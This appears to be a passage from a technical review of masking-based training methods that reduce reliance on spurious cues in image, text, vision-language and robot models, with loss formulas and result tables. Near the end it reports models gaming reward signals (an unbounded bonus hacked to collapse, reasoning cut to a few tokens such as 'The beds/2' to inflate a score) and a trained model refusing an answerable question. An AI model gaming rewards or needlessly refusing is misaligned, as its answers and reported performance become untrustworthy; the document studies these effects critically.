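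Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, as every method had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. This was probably because few comments in the main test set depended on identity terms. Among comments that contained a listed term, the methods that narrowed the gap were better at recognising harmless comments but worse at catching toxic ones.

Even when an identity term is masked, other words can still reveal the group. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where masking the first word of each sentence leaves "church" and "temple" visible. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the swapping method to change several identity terms in a text together. A mask would likewise have to cover "church" and "temple", although those words might be the ones that matter in a comment about architecture.

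## Training with irrelevant content masked and the label kept

Several methods hide a suspected spurious cue, such as "Spielberg", and train the model to predict the original label from what remains. They differ in how they choose what to hide and in what they do with the unmasked originals.

### Adding copies, replacing originals or penalising differences

A researcher can add the masked copies to the originals, replace the originals with them, or keep both and penalise the model when its outputs for the two differ. The choice matters in the invented film review example, where a classifier that could interpret 120 of the 200 reviews got 160 right if it ignored Spielberg's name and 184 if it used it. The table repeats the calculation with masked copies, assuming that the placeholder doesn't reveal which reviews named him.

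| Training reviews | Right if it ignores the name | Right if it uses the name | Gain from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 originals | 160 | 184 | 24 |
| 200 originals and 200 masked copies | 320 | 344 | 24 |
| 200 masked copies | 160 | 160 | 0 |

Adding masked copies leaves the gain at 24 because 80 of the 100 originals that name Spielberg are still positive. The copies may help indirectly by giving the model more practice at interpreting opinions, which leaves fewer errors that using the name would correct. Some programs mask each cue at random every time the model sees an example, a method that falls between adding masked copies and replacing the originals. If the program hides the name half the time, the average gain is 12.

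Replacing the original reviews with masked ones removes the gain, but it may not undo what a model has already learned. In a classifier that adds up word weights, a review without a given word contributes nothing to the gradient for that word's weight. During further training on masked reviews, the weight of 0.712 for "Spielberg" would stay the same while the weight for "interesting" grew. The effect on a neural network is harder to predict because it shares weights between features.

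A consistency penalty acts on the reliance directly. The loss becomes

L = L_task(x, y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x′))

where x′ is the masked copy of x, f gives the model's output probabilities, D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With weights of 0.712 for "Spielberg" and 0.576 for "interesting", the classifier gives the original review a 0.784 probability of being positive. Masking the name lowers this to 0.640, and the penalty disappears only when the name's weight reaches zero. But masking "interesting" lowers the probability to 0.671, so a penalty applied to the wrong word weakens the decisive content in just the same way.

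*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) compares ordinary training with two alternatives. The first, replacement, trains the network only on images with the background hidden. The second, which the paper introduces, splits the network's score for a class into contributions from each part of the image and penalizes any contribution from the background, whichever class it favours. The table gives accuracy in percent for a standard ResNet-50. In Waterbirds-100, every training waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs, with backgrounds that change between training and testing.

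| Test images | Ordinary training | Background hidden in training | Penalty on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-100, usual backgrounds | 98.7 | 91.2 | 94.4 |
| Waterbirds-100, opposite backgrounds | 41.7 | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet | 82.9 | 80.2 | 81.9 |
| ImageNet with replaced backgrounds | 74.8 | 72.9 | 75.8 |
| Spawrious, easy | 90.9 | 92.1 | 95.6 |
| Spawrious, medium | 79.5 | 85.0 | 91.3 |
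| Spawrious, hard | 81.5 | 78.5 | 87.5 |

Replacement helped greatly on Waterbirds-100 but did worse than ordinary training on two of the other shifted tests. When the network had a finer internal grid, replacement beat ordinary training by about one point on both. One likely problem is that the network has to classify whole photographs at test time, and the masked training images never taught it to ignore a background. The attribution maps fit this explanation. Replacement cut the background's share of the contributions from 46% to 22% on Waterbirds-100 but raised it slightly on Spawrious and ImageNet. The penalty lowered this share on every dataset, as expected, because it acts on the same maps that Setpal and Liu used to measure the share. The penalty also needs an outline of the object for every training image, and it doesn't extend naturally to vision transformers.

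### MaskTune: hiding what the model uses most

MaskTune needs no outlines and no list of suspected cues. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, proceed in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, use a variant of Grad-CAM to map the areas that contributed most to the predicted class, whether or not the prediction is right.
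3. Set the pixels to zero wherever the map exceeds its own mean by more than two standard deviations.
4. Train the same classifier on the masked copies alone, with the original labels, for one epoch (one pass through the data).

The researchers chose a threshold of two standard deviations because lower thresholds hid much of the image and three hid very little. They trained for only one epoch at a low learning rate because longer training or a higher rate made the classifier lose useful features.

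In the simplest test of MaskTune, a model classified handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9). During training, a small blue square appeared on 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones. At test time, it appeared on all the high digits and none of the low ones. MaskTune scored 98.3%, while masking randomly chosen areas scored 59.1%, so the choice of region mattered in this test.

The gains on photographs were smaller but still substantial. CelebA contains pictures of celebrities, which the classifier sorts by hair colour. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, so a classifier can learn to treat being male as a sign of dark hair. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "worst group" means the combination of label and cue with the lowest accuracy.

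| Test | Ordinary training | MaskTune |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 47.2 | 78.0 |
| CelebA, average | 95.6 | 91.3 |
| Waterbirds (corrected), worst group | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Waterbirds (corrected), average | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| ImageNet-9, original images | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet-9, no background | 85.6 | 88.1 |

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues fixed wrong species labels in Waterbirds and removed images in which the pasted background already contained a bird. They report that these corrections raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 60% to 80.8%, a much larger improvement than MaskTune then added. Bad data had evidently caused some of the errors that looked like reliance on the background.

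One round of masking may also not be enough. When the researchers put two coloured squares on the digits, MaskTune scored 24.7% after one round. A second round, which kept the first masks and added new ones, raised this to 97.0%. Starting each round from the unmasked images did not work, presumably because the first square was visible again. The researchers also say that MaskTune may entirely miss cues that have no region to mask, such as a faint tint that a camera adds to every pixel.

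### When the most-used region is the object itself

The main objection to MaskTune is that it can mask relevant content, because attribution scores are ambiguous. If the classifier mostly uses the bird, MaskTune hides the bird and leaves the lake as the best remaining clue. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues accept that the mask will sometimes cover decisive content, but argue that this does little harm because a classifier that can't see a cow's head will learn to use its skin as well. On ImageNet, where they weren't targeting a particular cue, overall accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%. Accuracy on missiles rose from 25% to 80%, so accuracy on some other classes must have fallen.

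*Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) checked which parts of an image ordinarily trained classifiers use. On Waterbirds, the bird's pixels had higher average scores than the background's, contrary to MaskTune's assumption. In Dominoes, each image combines a car or truck with a handwritten 0 or 1 that matches the label 90% of the time. The digit scored higher than the vehicle, consistent with MaskTune's assumption.

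MaskTune did well on Waterbirds and badly on Dominoes, the opposite of what we would expect if hiding the object were the main danger. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent and includes DaC, the paper's own method.

| Data | Ordinary training | MaskTune | DaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 86.4 | 92.3 |
| Dominoes | 72.8 | 65.8 | 89.2 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs indoors and outdoors) | 61.3 | 66.3 | 78.3 |
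| CelebA | 41.7 | 79.4 | 81.9 |

The Waterbirds comparison is doubtful because MaskTune's figures match the original paper's to the last decimal, including the spread. They probably come from the corrected images, on which ordinary training scores about 80%. Even so, MaskTune improved on ordinary training when the bird was the most-used region, possibly because hiding the most-used part of a bird leaves enough of it visible to support the label. The failure on Dominoes is harder to explain. The mask may have left part of the digit visible, or one epoch without the digit may not have been enough for the model to stop relying on it.

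DaC addresses the objection by trying both assumptions. It masks more and more of the lowest-scoring pixels until the classifier's error rises sharply, which separates the part of the image the classifier uses most from the rest. It then combines one part with the other part of an image from a different class, and retrains the classifier's final layer on the originals and composites. One version labels each composite with the class of the image that supplied the part the classifier uses most, and the other version uses the class of the image that supplied the rest. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues keep whichever version has the better worst-group accuracy on validation data.

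Their comparison of the two versions shows how much this choice can matter. On Waterbirds, trusting the most-used part gave 88.4% and trusting the rest gave 22.6%. On Dominoes, the figures were 19.6% and 89.2%. On CelebA they were almost equal, at 84.6% and 83.9%, apparently because some of the hair fell on both sides of the mask. The guard works when the scores separate the object from the cue, but it needs validation images with labels for the cue, which MaskTune was designed to do without. The results also come from composites, so they don't show how well the same choice would work with plain masks.

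### Soft masking: hiding words with varying probability

A sentence has less to spare than a photograph of a bird. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, give the example "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", where a program that hides the highest-scoring word would hide "excellent". DBR adds a consistency penalty to BERT's ordinary training loss, and tries to protect such words by masking softly:

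- A first BERT, trained in the usual way, scores each word's contribution to the correct label. The program selects the three highest.
- A small network receives only those three words and predicts the label. The program measures how unevenly it spreads its probabilities over the labels, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 within each batch.
- The program masks the three words with that probability, drawing new masks in each epoch, and penalises a second BERT for giving different outputs with and without the mask.

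The guard is based on the idea that an example probably contains a shortcut if three words are enough to predict its label, but words that really do determine the label also predict it. Suppose the small network gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the three words that include "excellent", while its probabilities for other reviews in the batch range from 0.50 to 0.99. The variances are 0.405 for this review, 0 for the least certain and 0.480 for the most certain, so the program masks "excellent" with a probability of 0.405/0.480, or 84%. The guard therefore gives "excellent" little protection, even though this example is the motivation for the guard.

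The small network's accuracy also seems too high to be a measure of shortcuts. On MNLI it predicted 97% of the labels from three words, while BERT labels only 84.5% of new pairs correctly from the full sentences. This is probably because the program used the correct labels to choose the words, and the first BERT had already trained on the same pairs for 12 epochs.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The FEVER task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, and the two symmetric sets contain altered pairs designed to make shortcuts fail. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and PAWS applies the same task to pairs that share most of their words.

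| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Always masking | Soft masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| HANS (shifted) | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| FEVER Symmetric 1 (shifted) | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| FEVER Symmetric 2 (shifted) | 63.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS (shifted) | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

Both kinds of masking usually helped on the shifted sets, though even the better one got fewer than half of the PAWS pairs right. An older method, which gives less weight to examples that are easy for a biased model, reached 57.4% on PAWS but lost almost six points on QQP.

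Soft masking beat constant masking on every test set, which Li and colleagues take as support for the guard. But soft masking also hides fewer words, which could also explain the improvement. To show that the guard picks the right examples, they would need a third model that masks at the same average rate regardless of the small network's predictions. The largest gain was 4.1 points on the first symmetric set, or about 29 of its 712 pairs.

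### Attribution-guided masking: checking that the prediction stays the same

The attribution-guided masking of Harkare and colleagues has a more direct safeguard. After a language model fills in the masked tokens, the method keeps the new copy only if the classifier's prediction stays the same. It flags every token whose attribution exceeds the 75th percentile for its text. In the five-word text "This Spielberg film was wonderful", it would flag only the highest-scoring word.

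The check can pass a copy whose label is no longer correct. In a positive review, the names of the director, studio and lead actor may each carry less weight than "wonderful" but more weight combined. If the language model replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful", the classifier still predicts "positive" and the copy stays in the training data.

The copies turn out to matter little anyway. The full loss is

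L = L_task + 0.1 · L_mask + 0.1 · L_CCL

where L_mask is the average squared attribution of the flagged tokens in the original text, and L_CCL is the squared distance between the classifier's internal representations of the original and the copy. Only L_CCL uses the masked copies. L_mask, despite its name, hides nothing. It penalises the classifier for concentrating on a few words, and "wonderful" has no protection from it.

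Harkare and colleagues trained RoBERTa on three of four sources (film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets), tested it on the fourth, and repeated this with eight random seeds. The table shows the drop in F1 when tweets were the test set.

| Version | Drop in F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.244 ± 0.015 |
| Without L_CCL, so without copies or check | 0.244 ± 0.023 |
| Without L_mask, with randomly chosen tokens in the copies | 0.260 ± 0.028 |
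| Full method with randomly chosen tokens | 0.261 ± 0.020 |

Removing the guard along with the copies made no difference to the average, so the ablation gives no evidence that the guard works. The evidence for choosing tokens by attribution is slightly stronger, but the 0.017 advantage over random tokens is only about 1.9 standard errors. On the other three test sources, all four versions did about equally well.

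The full method also did about as well as four established methods for transfer between domains, whose drops ranged from 0.238 to 0.264. The 0.271 drop mentioned earlier came from ordinary RoBERTa models that each trained on one source, so part of the improvement may come from more varied training data.

### Disaster posts: choosing by type

Masking the words with the highest attribution scores can hide the words that should decide the label. Seeberger and colleagues' disaster classifier avoids this problem by masking names, hashtags and numbers regardless of their scores, so it never hides "trapped" or "collapsed" merely because the classifier relies on them. The ablation removes all masking at once, so it doesn't show whether masking numbers, the most doubtful of the three choices, helped.

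The researchers used three collections of Twitter posts and split them by date, so that the test posts came from disasters the classifier had not trained on. The simpler masking method, which hides the selected words 80% of the time, raised BERT's F1 scores from 68.6, 51.8 and 50.4 to 69.1, 54.4 and 52.7. The full system, which combines masking with two other components, reached 70.7, 56.3 and 54.1. One of those components is a small network that learns to predict the label from the names, hashtags and numbers alone. The system uses this network's predictions only during training, to make the main model less likely to learn the same cues.

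Simple masking had the second-best average of the methods tested, ahead of several that were more complicated. The paper doesn't compare it with masking random words at the same rate, so some of the gain may come from training on incomplete text in general.

### MaskVLA: hiding a robot's main camera

Masking has recently spread to robot control. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *MaskVLA*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that such models memorise the movements in a small set of demonstrations and rely too heavily on the main overhead camera. During fine-tuning, they black out the whole overhead image at randomly chosen moments, leave the two wrist cameras on, and keep the demonstrated movement as the target. At test time the robot uses all three cameras.

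The researchers fine-tuned the OpenVLA-OFT model on 50 simulated demonstrations of each task, then ran 100 trials per task with random lighting, textures and clutter. The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns give results for hiding a randomly chosen camera and for hiding separate patches of the overhead image.

| Task | No masking | Overhead 5% | Overhead 10% | Overhead 20% | Any camera 10% | Patches 10% |
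|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a bottle | 96 | 96 | 94 | 84 | 94 | 96 |
| Open a laptop | 68 | 66 | 80 | 62 | 60 | 72 |
| Put an object in a cabinet | 50 | 50 | 58 | 40 | 54 | 40 |
| Stack three bowls | 6 | 66 | 64 | 14 | 58 | 30 |
| Average | 55.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 50.0 | 66.5 | 59.5 |

The paper's main average, 75.0, uses the masking rate that scored best on each task in these same results. A fixed rate of 10% gives 74.0, so the selection adds little. More importantly, most of the improvement comes from stacking bowls. On a real two-armed robot, with 20 trials per task, Jiang and colleagues report success rates of 85% for placing a carrot, 85% for placing an orange, and 70% for adjusting cups, all higher than without masking.

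This is only loosely a label-keeping mask, because the robot often needs the overhead view to find the bowls. When that view is black, the correct movement may be impossible to work out from the wrist cameras, which probably explains why masking has to be rare. Hiding the view 10% of the time also leaves any spurious correlation intact in the other 90%, so the benefit may come more from learning to use the wrist cameras than from unlearning a cue. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) is closer to background masking because it hides the regions of the robot's view that are not salient.

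### How much a sentence and an image can lose

Most of an image can often be masked without changing its label. In Hard-ImageNet, a set of photographs with strong background cues, the object fills 14% of the image on average, so a perfect background mask would hide 86% of the pixels. Part of the object can usually be masked too. For example, a duck with its head hidden is still recognisable as a waterbird.

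MaskTune's threshold also limits the damage, because at most a fifth of any set of scores can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean (Cantelli's inequality). But the average object in Hard-ImageNet occupies less than a fifth of the image, so masking could still remove the whole object.

Hiding one word of a sentence, such as "excellent", can remove the evidence for its label. A long review can lose more words and still support its label because it usually repeats its opinion. DBR hides up to three tokens regardless of the text's length. In Li and colleagues' example, the pair "well it's been very interesting" and "It has been very intriguing" becomes "well it's been very [MASK]" and "It has been [MASK] [MASK]". A reader can't tell from the masked pair whether the second sentence follows from the first, but the penalty still trains BERT to give the same answer as before.

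To find how much can be masked before the label no longer fits, researchers would have to ask people to label the masked inputs, which none of these papers reports doing. A model's accuracy on those inputs isn't enough, because the model can guess the class from the background. Setpal and Liu found that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 still chose the right class 82% of the time when grey shapes covered the objects in Hard-ImageNet.

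## Training with decisive content masked and the target changed

A label-removing mask might hide the duck and leave the lake, so that neither "waterbird" nor "landbird" is correct. Training on the masked photograph can teach a classifier not to answer "waterbird" because of the lake, but the researcher has to decide what it should output instead. Researchers have trained models to lower the probability of the original class, copy another model's features, or answer "unknown", and have rewarded models when hiding the evidence makes their answers less likely. C2L, the text method described earlier, needs no target output because it trains only the distances between internal representations, while CSS, the question-answering method, assigns soft targets to the possible answers.

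### Lowering the probability of the original class

*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) compared three losses for images with the object removed. In the table, p is the classifier's list of probabilities, p_y is its probability for the original class y, and U is the uniform distribution. The last column assumes nine classes, including "bird".

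| Target | Loss | Output that minimises the loss after the bird is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Not the original class | −log(1 − p_y) | "Bird" at 0, the rest in any proportion |
| All classes equally | D_KL(U over all classes ‖ p) | Every class at 1/9 |
| All other classes equally | D_KL(U over the other classes ‖ p) | "Bird" at 0, every other class at 1/8 |

The loss −log(1 − p_y) worked best at removing spurious correlations. Training towards equal probability for all classes did little, even though that seems the most appropriate target when the decisive content is masked. One possible reason is that the classifier keeps learning to associate water with waterbirds from the ordinary photographs in the training data. Suppose it adds a number b to its score for "waterbird" whenever it detects water. When the image shows a lake with the bird masked, the equal target pulls b towards zero, while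 −log(1 − p_y) keeps pushing it below zero, which counteracts the effect of the ordinary photographs more strongly.

This can go too far when there are only two classes. "Not waterbird" then means "landbird", so the loss trains the classifier to label an empty lake as a landbird.

Chang and colleagues added two altered copies of each training image. They started from human annotations that mark the object with r = 1 and the background with r = 0. With x as the image and x̂ as the fill, the copies are

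x₋ = (1 − r)·x + r·x̂ (object removed)

x₊ = r·x + (1 − r)·x̂

and the full loss is

L = −log p_y(x) − log(1 − p_y(x₋)) − log p_y(x₊)

The copy x₊ has a label-keeping mask, so it keeps the original class as its target. The researchers also tested each kind of copy separately. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over three runs on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training birds of each type appear on their usual background. Standard deviations are included for the opposite backgrounds.

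| Copies added to the training data | Usual backgrounds | Opposite backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 76.1 ± 0.4 |
| Bird replaced by generated background | 95.2 | 85.6 ± 0.3 |
| Bird replaced by grey | 96.0 | 81.9 ± 4.9 |
| Bird replaced by tiles of the background | 96.1 | 81.6 ± 3.6 |
| Bird replaced by noise | 98.1 | 73.2 ± 1.2 |
| Bird's pixels shuffled | 98.1 | 71.7 ± 0.6 |
| Background replaced by noise | 98.4 | 80.7 ± 0.2 |
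| Bird replaced by generated background, and background replaced by noise | 94.8 | 89.6 ± 0.7 |

Removing the bird helped or harmed the classifier depending on what filled the gap. Noise and shuffled pixels leave a speckled patch that appears only in images with the changed target. The classifier can therefore learn to reverse its answer when it detects speckles, without relying any less on the lake. This would explain why its accuracy on the usual backgrounds hardly changed. Generated background leaves fewer traces of the edit and gave the largest gain of any single fill.

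On ImageNet-9, copies with the object removed and copies with the background shuffled seemed to help in different ways. When test images had a background from another class, accuracy was 47.5% with ordinary training, 50.0% with copies replacing the object with generated background, 53.3% with copies shuffling the background's pixels, and 54.2% with both. Shuffled backgrounds also raised accuracy on the original images from 82.0% to 83.5%, so some of their benefit probably came from extra training in recognising objects. The model trained with objects removed was less accurate, but its predictions changed least when the background changed.

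Results were weaker on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, where the correlation between animals and backgrounds arose naturally. At camera locations absent from the training data, ordinary training achieved an AUC of 70.2, and the five ways of removing the animal scored between 68.9 and 70.8. The best combination of the two kinds of copy reached 72.3 ± 2.1. A penalty on the model's sensitivity to background pixels did about as well on its own, at 72.2. Chang and colleagues note that they had not adapted the inpainting model to these photographs.

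### Copying a pretrained model's features

In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) give masked images no label. They fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and keep an unchanged copy of the pretrained model as a teacher. They train the fine-tuned model to match the teacher's internal features on masked images.

The reasoning starts from a causal graph. A hidden factor, such as where the photographs were taken, influences both the kind of object and the setting. The kind of object determines how the object looks, and the setting determines how the rest of the image looks. If every red admiral butterfly in a data set is on a flower, flowers predict the label through the hidden factor, although they don't make an insect a red admiral. CLIP has learned from more varied images, so it should be better at separating the butterfly from the flower,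 but fine-tuning on the narrower data can undo this.

The loss is

L = L_CE(g(f(x)), y) + β · L_MSE(f̂(x′), f(x′))

where f is the image encoder being fine-tuned, g is its classification layer, f̂ is the unchanged teacher and x′ is the masked copy of image x. L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, L_MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of features, and β is 30. If x′ shows an empty lake, the target is however the teacher represents an empty lake.

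A class activation map from the model being fine-tuned divides the image patches into object and context. Xiao and colleagues masked the object patches, the context patches, or random patches. They then dropped the masked patches, replaced them all with patches from one other image, or replaced each with a patch from a different image. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on five shifted test sets.

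| Masked patches | Dropped | Filled from one image | Filled from several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.2 | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| Context | 51.1 | 52.6 | 51.1 |
| Object | 51.9 | 53.1 | 52.6 |

The teacher's features account for most of the improvement. Copying them on unmasked images raised the average from 44.2% to 51.3%, and the best form of masking added only 1.8 points. With patches from one image, masking the object rather than random patches made a difference of only 0.4 points, so the results give little support for carefully choosing which patches to mask. The next table gives the results for each test set.

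| Test set | Pretrained CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | Teacher, no masking | Teacher, object masked and filled from one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.4 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 55.9 | 64.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 69.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 42.3 | 39.8 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
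| ObjectNet (unusual viewpoints and backgrounds) | 44.5 | 39.5 | 45.3 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that other models misclassify) | 31.4 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 33.8 |

Masking helped most on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. ObjectNet deliberately changes the backgrounds, so the gain there is at least consistent with less reliance on context. But WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, reached 52.4% across the five shifted sets without any masking.

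Xiao and colleagues refill the masked region with patches from another image because the fine-tuned model learns from a masked copy only when its output differs from the teacher's. If the mask hides the context and leaves the butterfly intact, both models can recognise the butterfly. Adding context from another photograph may mislead the fine-tuned model but not the teacher. If the mask is meant to hide the butterfly, the outputs should differ even without refilling, but in a check on dogs, cats and birds, the masks hid only 23% to 65% of the object at the thresholds used in the experiments. The teacher could therefore often still recognise the animal, and patches from another image make this harder.

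If a mask leaves part of a duck visible, Chang and colleagues' loss would teach the classifier that a half-hidden duck is not a waterbird. Incomplete masks would be a less serious problem when the target is the teacher's features, because these can still reflect the visible part of the duck.

However, the teacher may share the bias. If CLIP represents an empty lake much as it represents a duck, the loss trains the fine-tuned model to do the same. Xiao and colleagues did not test a teacher with a known bias. Even an unbiased teacher may not remove the bias, because its features should still encode the lake. The classification layer g learns only from ordinary photographs, so it can put weight on that information. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not constrain this layer.

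### Answering "unknown"

A vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in words, can say that it doesn't know. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *DeFacto*, train such a model on three versions of each image. For the question "What does his shirt say?", one version is intact, one hides the man and his shirt, and one hides irrelevant regions. When the shirt is hidden, the reward is

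R = ρ if the answer is "unknown"

R = −γ_guess if it is a wrong guess

R = −γ_guess − γ_corr if it is the original answer

where ρ, γ_guess and γ_corr are positive constants. On the other two versions, the model gains a point for the correct answer and loses some reward for "unknown". The version with irrelevant regions hidden matters because otherwise the model could learn to answer "unknown" whenever it detects a mask.

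The original answer receives the heaviest penalty because a model shouldn't be able to read the lettering on a masked shirt. This is reasonable if the mask is complete. But a detection program chooses which regions to mask, and if it misses part of the lettering, the model loses reward for reading it correctly.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) uses more specific targets. The model should say that a blank image is blank, and that a wrong image doesn't show what the question asks about. The paper argues that training a model to prefer the right image over a wrong one cannot teach it what to answer when no valid image is present.

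### Rewarding answers that depend on the evidence

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 reward the model if hiding the evidence makes its original answer less likely, without specifying an answer for the masked image. Most of them build on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question, scores each one, and makes the better-than-average answers more likely.

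If the score depends only on whether the answer is correct, a lucky guess scores as well as careful observation. *Evidence-RL* (2026) gives the example of two answers of "4" to a question about a car's wheels. One comes from assuming the usual two wheels at the front and two at the rear, and the other from counting one at the front, two at the rear and a spare.

An earlier method, PAPO, rewards dependence on the image as a whole. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, hide about 60% of the image's patches at random and give a bonus when this changes the probability of the model's answer. They warn that the model may "hack" the bonus, which has no upper limit, until its performance collapses. A model could also earn the bonus by losing confidence after any disturbance, whether or not the hidden patches mattered.

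*Evidence-RL* addresses this by comparing the evidence with other regions of the same size. The evidence region is a box around an object, taken from existing annotations. The program also picks three control regions that barely overlap with it. It hides each region in turn by replacing the image tokens there with the average of neighbouring tokens, and measures

s(region) = log P(answer | full image) − log P(answer | region hidden)

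It then compares the drop for the evidence region with the mean and standard deviation of the drops for the controls:

m = tanh[(s_evidence − mean of s_control) / (standard deviation of s_control + ε)]

where ε is a small constant. The reward is

R = R_ans · g(m) + 0.1·m, with g(m) = ½[1 + tanh(m/0.2)]

where R_ans is the score for correctness.

For example, suppose four models are asked how many ducks are on a lake, and all give the same correct answer for different reasons. The drops below are invented, and ε is ignored unless all the drops are zero.

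| What the answer depends on | Drop with ducks hidden | Drops with control regions hidden | m | g(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ducks | 1.0 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Any part of the image | 1.0 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The lake | 0.2 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nothing in the image | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the top row, the controls have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.245, so m = tanh(0.5/0.245) = 0.97. In the second row, hiding the ducks causes the same drop, but so does hiding anything else, so the model gets only half the credit for a correct answer. A reward based only on the drop for the ducks would be the same for both answers.

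One weakness of the comparison is that it divides by the spread of only three controls. If their drops were 0, 0.01 and 0.02, a drop of 0.05 for the ducks would make m almost 1, unless ε were large enough. The model could then get almost full credit even though hiding the ducks barely affected its answer.

### Tests of the control regions

*Evidence-RL* directly tests whether the reward depends on hiding the right region. With the annotated boxes, m averaged 0.268 over seven kinds of question. When the program treated a box around a random object as the evidence, the average fell to 0.015, so hiding just any object produced almost no reward.

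The signal is still noisy for individual questions. On 500 counting questions, hiding the evidence region lowered the answer's log-probability by 2.57 on average, compared with 0.64 for the control regions. But hiding the evidence region had the larger effect on only 63.4% of these questions, and on only 55.0% of questions about whether an object was present. Some of these failures may come from the boxes, which mark objects regardless of the question.

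*Evidence-RL* raised the average score across nine benchmarks by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 5.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. Training Qwen3.5-9B on the same data but rewarding only correct answers gave an average of 61.2, slightly below the untrained model's 62.5, while *Evidence-RL* gave 73.8. With PAPO, the average fell to 41.1 because the model began to repeat itself.

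*Evidence-RL*'s average advantage of 12.6 points over rewarding only correctness is partly due to MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions. Rewarding only correctness cut the MMMU score from 66.2 to 36.0, while *Evidence-RL* raised it to 75.7. Without this benchmark, the average advantage is 9.2 points. On VLMsAreBlind, a test of simple visual perception, the two rewards gave almost the same score (72.9 and 73.1).

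Control regions don't prevent every way of gaming the reward. In one variant, the program averaged the evidence signal over every token of the model's reasoning. The model learned to cut its reasoning on counting questions to 3.6 tokens, such as "The beds/2", compared with 49.3 when the program scored only the final answer. Dropping connecting words raised the average signal without improving the model's use of the image. This variant earned more reward in training but improved the benchmark average slightly less.

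The reward can also discourage the model from using legitimate knowledge. One test paired a blank image with a question about the mass of a cement truck. The model correctly chose 20 tons over 20 pounds and 20 ounces before training, but afterwards it replied "Cannot determine from image". *Evidence-RL* presents this as the intended behaviour, but the question doesn't require an image, and knowledge about trucks isn't a spurious cue. The effect did not extend to text-only questions, where accuracy across eight benchmarks fell by just 0.27 points on average.

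### CFPO and VC-OPD: no control regions

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CFPO*, need no boxes. Their method finds the parts of the image that receive unusually strong attention from the question, more than two standard deviations above the mean. It replaces their content with the average of all the image tokens and gives the model a bonus of

r − ln r − 1, where r = P(answer | full image) / P(answer | those parts suppressed)

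If suppressing them lowers the answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.15, r is 4 and the bonus is 4 − 1.39 − 1 = 1.61. But if the probability rises from 0.15 to 0.60, r is 0.25 and the bonus is still 0.64. The formula rewards change in either direction, so a model can earn a bonus for an answer that its own evidence makes less likely.

Choosing the region by attention carries the same risk here as in other methods that use attention scores. If a model attends to the lake when it names the bird, CFPO suppresses the lake and rewards the model for relying on it. The model also earns the ordinary reward for a correct answer, but on biased training data, relying on the lake usually produces correct answers.

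The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks, in percent, for a model with 3 billion parameters. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Reinforcement learning method | No masking | PAPO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.9 | 54.6 | 55.3 |
| DAPO | 55.6 | 57.2 | 58.5 |

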